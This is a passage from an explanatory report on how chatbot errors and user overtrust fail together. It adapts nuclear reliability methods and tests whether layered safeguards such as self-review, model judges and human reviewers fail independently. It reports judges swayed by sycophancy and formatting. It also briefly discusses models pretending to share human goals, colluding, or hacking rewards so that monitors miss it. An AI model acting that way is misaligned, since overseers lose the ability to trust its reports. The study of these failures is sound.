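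### Alpha factors and their causes

The *alpha factor* method uses counts of past failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines each alpha factor as the share of failure events in which a given number of components fail from the same cause. If a pair of pumps has had 95 failures of one pump and 5 of both from the same cause, the alpha factor for two pumps is 5%.

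This method allows for groups of any size, but someone has to decide which joint failures had a shared cause. At a nuclear plant, it is often reasonable to guess that a joint failure did, because two pumps seldom fail together by coincidence. Chatbots and their users fail far more often, so coincidental joint failures are more common. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, there were 140 on which the model's own answer was wrong and a user also accepted a planted error. The product rule predicts 80 such questions even without a shared cause, and no one can tell from the record of a single question whether its two failures shared a cause.

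Unlike chatbot evaluators, nuclear engineers also have a shortage of data. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause events a year at US plants between 1997 and 2001, but about 3 a year between 2017 and 2020. To compensate, analysts combine the few events for each type of equipment with a starting estimate based on a wider set of data. Ma and colleagues found that these starting estimates are about two to three times higher than the general estimate for strainers, which filter debris from water, and 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators. Dependence between model errors and user overtrust could vary as much between types of question, for example medical and legal, so evaluators should not assume that one figure applies to both.

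O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, developed a version that calculates a separate alpha factor for each cause. The *causal alpha factor* for two components is:

alpha for a cause = failures of both components from that cause ÷ all failures from that cause

For one kind of failure in motor-driven pumps, the general alpha factor is 1.07%, but the factor is 1.52% for design faults, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for environmental causes. These three of the five causes can exceed the general figure because each cause's alpha factor is a share of that cause's own failures. The general figure is the average of the five factors, weighted by the number of failures each cause produces.

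This version is easier to adapt to a chatbot. The evaluator treats each model error as a failure event and counts how often users miss it. The following figures are invented.

| Main cause of the model's error | Wrong answers | Accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| User's stated wrong belief | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Other | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 54% |

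The breakdown helps with forecasting. If the chatbot moves to a market where users state twice as many wrong beliefs, and errors of that kind double to 40, users will accept 72 of 120 errors. Accepted errors rise by a third, even though users still accept the same share of errors from each cause.

The causal alpha factor method works only if each error has one main cause. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) explains why this is a problem even for pumps. In one example, maintenance staff left a pump's control cabinet badly sealed, a steam pipe later leaked, and the humidity made the pump fail. The unsealed cabinet was a *conditioning event*, which made the pump vulnerable, and the leak was a *trigger event*, which made it fail. The database allows only one cause per failure, and usually records the most immediate one. Similarly, a chatbot's warmth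 may make it vulnerable to a user's mistaken belief, and an evaluator who has to pick one of these as the cause will probably pick the belief.

Wishart and colleagues suggest letting analysts divide an event between causes, for example half to wear and half to poor maintenance. For a trait such as warmth, evaluators can randomly assign users to a warm or a neutral version of the model, so they don't have to decide what caused any particular error.

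If she labels causes, she should label the errors users caught as carefully as the ones they accepted. In the nuclear data, failures with an unknown cause include 2 common-cause events and about 438 independent failures. Wishart and colleagues think the imbalance probably reflects how analysts record causes, not a real difference in risk. They suggest that analysts may spend more time investigating failures that involve several components.

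Splitting data by cause also leaves few events in each group. About a quarter of the published causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning roughly that the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle estimate. Wishart and colleagues recommend leaving such estimates out of future datasets. Ma and colleagues prefer general alpha factors based on component type to causal ones, partly because the causal ones combine data from dissimilar equipment.

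### Shocks that disable and shocks that weaken

*Shock models* treat a common cause as an event that strikes all the components at once. A *lethal* shock disables all of them. A *non-lethal* shock only makes each one more likely to fail. If a shock is present for a share s of questions, then:

P(both fail) = s × p₁ × q₁ + (1 − s) × p₀ × q₀

Here p₁ and q₁ are the error rate and miss rate during a shock, and p₀ and q₀ are the rates at other times. In a lethal shock, p₁ and q₁ both equal 1.

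A falsehood that appears in nearly every source may be the closest thing to a lethal shock for a chatbot and its user, because the model repeats it and a user who checks finds it confirmed. A trait such as warmth is a non-lethal shock. In the earlier planning figures, warmth raises the error rate from 10% to 17.4% and the miss rate from 40% to 57.8%, but more than four out of five warm answers are still right, and users catch about two-fifths of the wrong ones.

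The beta-factor model assumes that every common cause is a lethal shock, meaning one that makes all components fail together, so it describes traits poorly. In the planning figures, the two failures are independent within the warm version, so an evaluator who fitted a beta factor to that version alone would get zero.

Wishart and colleagues raise a similar objection to how nuclear databases treat extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a plant's water intake. The alpha factor for two components failing together under such stress is 0.219, about ten times the average. They argue that because the stress is an identifiable event, analysts should model it and then raise the failure probabilities that follow from it, rather than treat the failures as common-cause failures occurring at random. Evaluators can do the same with a trait, since they know which version each user received.

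### The user as a standby barrier

Most of these methods describe components that work side by side. A user who checks answers is more like a standby generator, because her ability to catch errors matters only when the model makes one.

*Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of dependence between human actions at a nuclear plant. (This is not the Cheng who studied sycophantic advice.) All three can apply to a chatbot and its user.

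- *Sequential* dependence means that the later action is needed only if the earlier one has a particular outcome. The user has an error to catch only if the model has made one. This does not by itself change her miss rate.
- *Static causal* dependence means that both actions share an underlying condition, such as a confusing procedure. Failure of the earlier action is then evidence that the condition is bad. A model error is likewise evidence that the question is hard, and so that the user will miss the error.
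- *Dynamic causal* dependence means that the earlier failure changes the conditions for the later action, for example by leaving operators with less time. A wrong answer does this if it gives the user a false reason to trust what follows.

For a standby barrier, the joint failure rate is the error rate multiplied by the barrier's miss rate *on demand*, meaning when it is needed. Testing a standby generator on a calm day may not show how it will perform in the storm that cuts the power. Similarly, a test with evenly planted errors may not show how often users miss the errors a model actually makes.

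### Five levels of dependence

Nuclear analysts have a separate tradition for people, whose mistakes they can't count as easily as pump failures. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Swain and Guttmann set out in a handbook in 1983. It starts from k, the probability that someone fails at a task if an earlier failure has no influence. It then moves this probability part of the way towards certainty:

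P(later failure, given earlier failure) = a + (1 − a) × k

The fraction a is the *degree of dependence*, which has five possible values in THERP. The table shows the result of each value for a rare failure and for a miss rate of 40%. The last column assumes that the model errs on 10% of questions.

| Level | Degree of dependence | If k is 1% | If k is 40% | Joint failure, k = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
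| Zero | 0% | 1.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% |
| Low | 5% | 6.0% | 43.0% | 4.3% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 15.1% | 48.6% | 4.9% |
| High | 50% | 50.5% | 70.0% | 7.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

Low dependence multiplies the rare failure's probability by six but raises the 40% miss rate by only three percentage points. The dependence levels make sense for trained operators who seldom fail. For chatbot users, the gap between moderate and high dependence is too wide to be useful, so evaluators should estimate the degree of dependence rather than just choose a level.

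The levels also have little evidence behind them. An earlier NRC version of the handbook explains that its writers rejected a logarithmic scale because it made some joint failures seem implausibly rare. They also rejected levels at about a quarter, a half and three-quarters because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. They chose the present set to give "believable answers" and called the numbers interim values, but analysts have used them for more than forty years.

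Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, say that the values never had a documented technical basis. They rearrange the THERP formula so that analysts can estimate the degree of dependence from data:

a = (m/w − k) ÷ (1 − k)

Here w is the number of trials in which the earlier action failed, and m is the number in which both failed. For a chatbot, m/w is the miss rate. The formula gives the miss rate's excess over k as a fraction of the largest possible excess, 1 − k.

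Yang and Park tried this on student operators using a simplified nuclear simulator. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated degrees of dependence from 20% to 100%. The estimates are very rough because only one or two people failed at both actions in any pair. In one pair, 4 of 12 people failed at the earlier action and 1 of those 4 also failed at the later one, which gives 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 81%. Yang and Park also had to assume k was 0.001, because they believed earlier actions had influenced every action in the data.

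### Applying the estimator to people with AI help

Evaluators of chatbots can measure k from blind answers instead of assuming it. In the study of AI oversight by Shi and colleagues, on items that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, 63.3% of unassisted answers were wrong, compared with 79.4% of answers from people who saw its suggestions:

a = (0.794 − 0.633) ÷ (1 − 0.633) = 44%

For people who received help from Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives 40%. Both figures are closer to THERP's "high" level than to any other. If items are independent of one another, the 95% intervals are roughly 36% to 50% for Sonnet and 32% to 47% for Gemini. These estimates hold only if the models' help caused the difference.

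The choice of k determines what the result means. With k as the unassisted error rate on *all* items (37.5%), the degree of dependence for Sonnet rises to 67%. This larger figure includes shared difficulty as well as influence. To separate them, apply the formula to the unassisted answers, which gives 41% for difficulty. The two parts combine like this:

1 − 0.67 = (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.44)

On the items Sonnet gets wrong, difficulty reduces people's chance of being right by 41%, and seeing Sonnet's suggestions reduces the remaining chance by 44%. If a report gives a degree of dependence without stating k, readers can't tell which of the three figures it is.

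*Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), a newer method from the US regulator, combines causes in the same way. Analysts list how an earlier failure could change the conditions for a later action. For example, operators may still believe the wrong diagnosis, or both tasks may need the same staff. Analysts then give each effect that applies its own probability. The quick version of the method treats the later action's ordinary chance of failure and each of these effects as separate ways to fail, so the action succeeds only if none of them occurs. With only one effect, this is the THERP formula with the effect's probability in place of a.

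Common-cause methods would help an evaluator who has no joint data yet, because she has to say why she expects model errors and user overtrust to be dependent. For a chatbot, her reasons might include a misleading explanation, a warm tone and an answer that matches the user's belief. But the probabilities would be guesses until someone measured them, and she could not rely on the values nuclear analysts use for control rooms.

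Both methods account only for dependence that makes failure more likely. Kichline and colleagues note that current practice doesn't treat an earlier success as lowering the probability of a later failure, and Yang and Park set any negative degree of dependence to zero. Cheng and colleagues do account for earlier success, and in their case study it lowered the estimated probability that the next action would fail. Evaluators should report negative values too, because setting them to zero would hide a possible benefit like the one in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people who saw two possible answers did slightly better even on items the model got wrong.

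### Two signatures of a trait

A trait leaves one sign in a comparison between versions of a model and a different one in pooled data. In the planning figures, switching every user from the neutral version to the warm one multiplies the error rate by 1.74 and the miss rate by about 1.45, so joint failure rises by a factor of 2.5. In data pooled from both versions, the sign is an excess over the product rule. The formula for a non-lethal shock gives its size:

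excess joint error = s × (1 − s) × (p₁ − p₀) × (q₁ − q₀)

Here s is the share of users with the warm version. The excess is the product of two differences, each less than 1, and a factor of at most a quarter.

| Share of users with the warm version | Joint failure | Product rule | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00% | 4.00% | 0 |
| 10% | 4.61% | 4.49% | 0.12 points |
| 50% | 7.03% | 6.70% | 0.33 points |
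| 90% | 9.45% | 9.33% | 0.12 points |
| 100% | 10.06% | 10.06% | 0 |

Joint failure rises by about six percentage points from the top row to the bottom, but the excess is never more than a third of a point. When every user has the warm version, the harm is greatest and the excess is zero.

THERP's measure also fails to show the harm. With half the users on each version, the miss rate is 48.9% overall but 51.3% on wrong answers, because the warm version produces more of them. The estimated degree of dependence is therefore 4.7%, which would count as low under THERP.

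A near-zero excess in pooled data therefore doesn't rule out the trait as a shared cause. An evaluator would need about 21,000 questions with both failures recorded to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess this small, compared with about 275 answers per version for the direct comparison.

Pooled data are better for finding causes that vary greatly between questions, such as difficulty. In the first example of easy and hard questions, difficulty produced an excess of 6.65 points.

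### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If an evaluator has an error rate and a miss rate from separate studies and can't measure them together, she can still bound the joint failure rate. The two failures can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so the upper bound is the smaller rate. If the rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable, and the lower bound is their sum minus 100%. Otherwise the lower bound is zero.

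With a 10% error rate and a 40% miss rate, joint failure is between 0% and 10%. The product rule gives 4%, which could be too low by a factor of at most 2.5. In general, the largest possible factor is 1 divided by the larger of the two rates. If a model and its user each failed on 1% of questions, the product rule could be too low by a factor of 100. Dependence can therefore distort an estimate most when both failures are rare, as in systems built for severe risks. When users accept most errors, the error rate matters more than dependence.

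These bounds hold only if both rates apply to the same questions, users and version of the model. A miss rate measured with a neutral chatbot gives no valid lower bound for a warm one. The upper bound is safer, because joint failure can't exceed the model's error rate whatever users do.

Dividing the questions into groups can tighten the bounds. In the example of easy and hard questions, the average error rate was 21% and the average miss rate was 45%, so joint failure could be anywhere from 0% to 21%. Among the hard questions, the rates were 40% and 80%. These add up to 120%, so at least 20% of hard questions must end in joint failure. Hard questions were half the total, which raises the overall lower bound to 10%. The product rule's estimate of 9.45% (the true rate was 16.1%) is below that bound, so an evaluator could reject it without observing any joint failures.

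### Uncertainty in the estimate

If an evaluator counts joint failures directly, the confidence interval for their rate is simple to calculate. For 40 joint failures in 1,000 answers, the 95% interval is about 3.0% to 5.4%. If she finds none, the rate may still be above zero. The upper 95% limit is then about 3 divided by the number of answers, so finding no joint failures in 300 answers is compatible with a rate of 1%.

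An estimate that multiplies an error rate by a miss rate on natural errors has to include the uncertainty in both. Suppose a model gets 200 of 2,000 answers wrong, and users accept 60 of a separate sample of 150 of its errors. The estimated joint failure rate is 4%, with an interval from about 3.2% to 5.1%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the miss rate, so showing users more wrong answers would narrow the interval more than testing the model on more questions.

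These calculations assume that each answer went to a different user. If users see several answers each, an evaluator can estimate the effective sample size by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (r − 1) × ρ, where r is the number of answers per user and ρ is the correlation between one user's outcomes. With ten answers per user and a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 answers provide about as much information as 270 from separate people. To account for both repeated users and repeated questions, the evaluator can resample whole users and whole questions and recalculate the rate each time.

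Uncertainty about a trait's effect can matter more than sampling error. The planning figures take the effect of warmth on the miss rate from the quiz by Yazan and colleagues. Even if the warm version's error rate were known exactly, that experiment's confidence interval would allow a joint failure rate from about 7.3% to 12.6%, compared with the planning figure of 10.1%. An evaluator who borrows the estimate should report this range.

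### A reporting template

Readers should be able to recalculate the joint failure rate from the report and see which dependence the rate includes. The example below is invented, but its rates are close to the planning figures. Each user saw one answer, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Version of the model | Warm version with its normal settings |
| Standard for an error | Contradicts an answer key written before the test |
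| What counts as acceptance | The user submits the chatbot's answer as her own |
| Questions and users | 2,000 questions sampled from real use; 2,000 regular users |
| Error rate | 348 of 2,000, or 17.4% (15.8% to 19.1%) |
| Miss rate on natural errors | 201 of 348, or 57.8% (52.5% to 62.8%) |
| Joint failure | 201 of 2,000, or 10.1% (8.8% to 11.4%) |
| Miss rate on errors planted evenly across the questions | 45%, so the product rule gives 7.8% and the excess is 2.2 points |
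| Same wrong answer given by people who had not seen the model's | 30% on the questions the model got wrong, so the degree of dependence is 40% |
| Neutral version on the same questions, with other users | 80 joint failures in 2,000, or 4.0% (3.2% to 5.0%) |
| Effect of the trait | Joint failure is 2.5 times as high in the warm version (2.0 to 3.2) |
| Bounds if joint failure had not been measured | 0% to 17.4% |
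| Not tested | Long conversations; users who are upset |

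## Test whether layered safeguards fail independently

A developer whose chatbot causes too many joint failures can add safeguard layers to stop errors before they cause harm. The model can review its own answer, a second model can judge it, the answer can carry citations or a warning, and a person can approve it before anyone acts. Adding layers works well if they miss different errors, but much less well if the confident tone that persuades the user also persuades the reviewers.

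### What a third layer is worth

Suppose each layer misses 10% of wrong answers. The last column of the table assumes a beta factor of 10%, meaning a tenth of each layer's misses come from a cause that disables every layer at once.

| Layers | Errors that pass all layers, if independent | With a 10% beta factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% |

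If the layers were independent, the third would stop 90% of the errors that got past the first two. With the shared cause, it stops about 41% of them, and a fourth layer stops only 6% of what remains. Adding layers can't bring the share of errors that get past all of them below 1%, because the shared cause alone lets 1% through. Halving the beta factor would lower that share to 0.59% with three layers, a much larger reduction than adding a fourth layer.

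### Do the same traits get errors past the checks?

When a model reviews its own answer, whatever led it to a wrong answer may still mislead it. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When the models checked answers in a fresh conversation, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. To find out whether the models were just lenient in general, the researchers had each one judge wrong answers from all six without telling it which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had written the answer itself.

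Other studies found similar problems with text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on errors that they could correct when the errors seemed to come from someone else. When the same errors appeared in their own output, the models left an average of 64.5% uncorrected. Inserting a word that signals a correction reduced this rate by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a developer kept only the answers that a checker accepted. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. One possible reason is that some newer models already check their work while answering, so a second check adds little.

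A second model avoids some of this, but sycophantic answers may sway it more than they would a person. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a model rewrite answers to make them more sycophantic while trying to keep everything else the same. Three commercial models used as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The model judges also favoured long and vague answers more than people did.

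In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models judge pairs of answers that differed only in formatting or padding. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
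| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. A preference for length is less general, and all five judges could recognise when a longer answer was more complete.

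Confident wording also raises the scores that reward models give answers during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research in which these models scored an answer higher when researchers added a higher stated confidence to it, and could rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one.

Most of these experiments measured which of two answers a judge preferred. A judge's preference, like a user's, does not show whether the judge would accept a wrong answer. None of the experiments gave a judge the same wrong answer in both a warm and a neutral style and counted how often the judge accepted each version.

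Citations and warnings only work if the user acts on them, so they are not really separate layers. ChatGPT users click on about 12% of references, as noted earlier, and an unopened reference can still make an answer look reliable. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and model judges. A warning on every answer, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. Whether a friendly tone makes users ignore a warning seems to be an open question. An evaluator should therefore measure the user's miss rate with the citations and warnings on screen, instead of multiplying the user's miss rate without them by a separate failure rate for each.

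A human reviewer has the same weaknesses as the user, though she may have more time or expertise and the flattery is not aimed at her. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues in which people rating answers often preferred sycophantic ones to truthful corrections. In Shi and colleagues' study of AI oversight, reviewers without AI help correctly judged 89.7% of detailed, unsafe plans for household robots, while those who saw a model's suggested answers correctly judged 81.2%. On a test of deception, when the model's top-ranked suggestion was wrong but another was right, reviewers who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time, although they could not see the ranking. The top-ranked suggestion may have come with the most convincing reason, or it may have been the mistake that people were inclined to make anyway.

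### How often separate programs and models fail together

In the classic 1986 test of independence, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating. They ran the programs on a million random inputs, and two or more failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

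In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using various models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failures came from the same mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program should find the smallest circle that encloses them, but many programs computed the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

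Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. But one program had 10,469 failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting therefore removed errors unique to one program but not those shared by two of the three.

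*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest values allowed, where a backup would be most useful.

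Models that answer questions also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. A check that compares two answers can flag an error only when the answers differ, so it misses the errors that models share.

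In the study by Shi and colleagues, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation (phi) of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. Sonnet was wrong on 33.0% of the held-out items, and both models were wrong on 25.1%. Gemini was right on about a quarter of Sonnet's errors, while people who had not seen Sonnet's answers were right on more than a third.

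Adding judges to a panel helps less when their errors are correlated. The formula for effective sample size given earlier can be used to calculate how many independent judges would be as useful as the panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. *Decision System Engineering*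 (2026) applies the same formula to twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9, and finds that they remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging their scores still removes most of the random noise, which makes the panel look more certain.

### A worked test with AI-text detectors

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test whether two layers fail independently and why the kind of error matters. The researchers used two detectors of AI-generated text, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Their statistical method assumed that the detectors' errors were independent, so they tested that assumption.

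The assumption of independence held for false alarms. The researchers ran both detectors on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, when almost no web pages contained AI text. Both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, compared with 5,422 expected by chance, a correlation of −0.002. But their misses had a correlation of 0.27 on RAID, a collection of texts known to come from AI models, and 0.18 on another collection. Comparing only texts of similar length lowered the RAID correlation only to 0.26, so length did not explain it. Someone who had tested the detectors only on human writing would have wrongly concluded that they were independent safeguards.

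Visokay and colleagues also tried Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the developer of Open Pangram. The joint miss rates below follow from the published results on RAID.

| Second detector, alongside Open Pangram | Open Pangram misses | Second detector misses | Product rule | Both miss | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 28.0% | 27.3% | 7.6% | 13.0% | 0.27 |
| Pangram 4 | 28.0% | 13.0% | 3.6% | 10.1% | 0.43 |

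Pangram 4's misses overlap more with Open Pangram's, as one would expect because they share a developer. Yet the two together miss fewer texts, because Pangram 4 is more accurate. The researchers had good reason to leave Pangram 4 out of a calculation that assumes independence, but it is the better second safeguard for English text like RAID's. The aim is a low joint miss rate, which can come from higher accuracy as well as lower correlation.

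Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found something similar with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose from 8.4% to 8.9% under another way of reading the models' judgements. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing families, probably because their checkers were judging answers that other models had written. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, no model judged its own work, so adding a second family could not reduce bias towards a model's own answers.

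### Testing a stack of safeguards

1. Collect the model's natural errors and run every layer on all of them. In normal use, later layers see only what earlier layers let through, but the test needs each layer's verdict on every error. Include some right answers too, since a layer that rejects everything would otherwise look perfect.
2. Count how often each pair of layers, and the whole set, misses the same error. Compare these counts with the product of the separate miss rates.
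3. Repeat the comparison among errors of similar difficulty, then between styles. In Kohli's study, splitting the items into three levels of difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, so difficulty may not account for much. For a trait such as warmth, give the layers the same errors in a neutral and a warm style. If warmth raises a model judge's miss rate from 20% to 40% and a human reviewer's from 30% to 50%, the errors that pass both rise from 6% to 20%, even if the two are independent within each style.
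4. Test the assembled stack with people who know about the other layers. A reviewer who sees that a second model has approved an answer may check it less carefully, so the miss rate from her separate test no longer applies.

A small test can easily miss dependence between layers. The three layers from the start of this section each miss 10% of errors and have a beta factor of 10%. All three miss the same error ten times as often as they would if they were independent, but a test with 100 natural errors still has a 34% chance of including none that all three miss. With 400 errors, the evaluator has an 80% chance of seeing at least three such misses, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the layers were independent. If the model errs on 10% of questions, she needs about 4,000 answers to collect 400 errors. Pairwise correlations are also a poor way to detect this dependence, since phi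 between any two of these layers is only 0.09.

In the coding experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had passed 200 random tests, yet 21 later failed on at least one of the million inputs. The main shared fault affected only about 419 of those inputs, so 200 random tests had only about an 8% chance of triggering it. Random tests alone are therefore a poor way to look for shared faults, and evaluators should add difficult and unusual cases.

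The layers' verdicts cannot replace an answer key. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by all judges produces no disagreement, so their scores don't reveal it. Gorbett and colleagues partly got around this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the share of pairs on which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on their joint miss rate. The method cannot detect cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

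### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Users can also misjudge how much more reliable an answer is when the layers agree. Suppose someone has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and asks two chatbots that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and they agree, the answer is right 94% of the time. If the second always gives the same answer as the first, the figure stays at 80%. Treating related sources as independent is called *correlation neglect*, and the resulting error can be large. When all nine models in Kohli's panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

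*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how AI advice affects a person who neglects correlation, meaning that she treats overlapping evidence as independent. The paper draws on experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people made this mistake with other sources. The effect depends on *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If overlap is low, the advice helps her despite the mistake. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse because she counts the same evidence twice, and only a stronger one helps. If overlap is high, she does best to decide alone or leave the decision to the AI. These results come from a mathematical model, not from observations of chatbot users.

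Sycophancy is an extreme form of overlap. If a user states a wrong belief and the model repeats it, the model has added no information, but the user may feel that a second source agrees with her. Asking another sycophantic chatbot the same question would seem to give her a third. A web search may not be a fully independent check either. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, though this does not show how often those pages repeat a chatbot's mistakes.

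### Do alignment techniques share failure conditions?

The same question arises for the methods developers use to make AI systems safe. In October 2025, Dung and Mai used argument rather than experiment to compare seven of these *alignment techniques* with seven conditions that could make them fail.

Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current training. They are learning from human feedback, learning from another AI's feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three share five conditions for failure:

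- AI capabilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Narrow training on something harmful makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The fourth is the weakness of training on approval described earlier, in which raters reward errors they fail to catch. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, has the same weakness.

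Dung and Mai think other combinations would be safer, such as debate with representation engineering, which changes patterns in a model's internal activity. Debate might expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering might not expose it, but it does not depend on judging answers. In their table, both fail together only under the last condition in the list. They also favour Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models, and so less attractive to companies.

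The table doesn't show how often techniques would fail together, because it records whether a condition could defeat a technique but not how likely this is. Two techniques might share a condition and still rarely fail on the same occasion. Some of the entries are also questionable. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification, one of the techniques, may be vulnerable to deception and to collusion between AIs, but they mark it as safe from both in the table. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, though they acknowledge that these could be useful layers because they work differently.

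Imperfect layers still help, as voting did for the coding agents. That is a good reason to use several techniques, but it does not justify multiplying their failure rates as if they failed independently. Dung and Mai's analysis makes independence implausible for the three cheap techniques, even if some of its entries are wrong.

### Making the layers less alike

A reviewer who answers before seeing the model's answer should form her first judgement without its influence. For people, the evidence is indirect. In the mammogram and oversight studies described earlier, people who had not seen the computer's output did better on the cases it got wrong, but the researchers had not randomly assigned them to that condition. Answering blind helps little when a model reviews itself. When Jin and colleagues had models solve a question again without seeing their first wrong answer, the models gave the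 same or a compatible answer 79% of the time.

Removing an answer's style before review would help if tone or formatting sways the reviewer. A developer could reduce each answer to a plain list of claims, keeping the stated confidence, and delete the user's feelings and beliefs from the question. The biases Soumik measured support removing the formatting. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models judged the same behaviour and opinions more critically when these seemed to come from a third party rather than the user, which supports deleting the user's feelings and beliefs. Neither study tested whether a plain list leads reviewers to catch more errors.

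Other changes make the judge less biased. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that length and other irrelevant features swayed a model less when it reasoned before giving a verdict. Soumik had judges reason step by step, score each answer against a list of criteria and repeat the comparison in reverse order. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for two other models were not statistically significant. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples that penalised the biases, which reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases.

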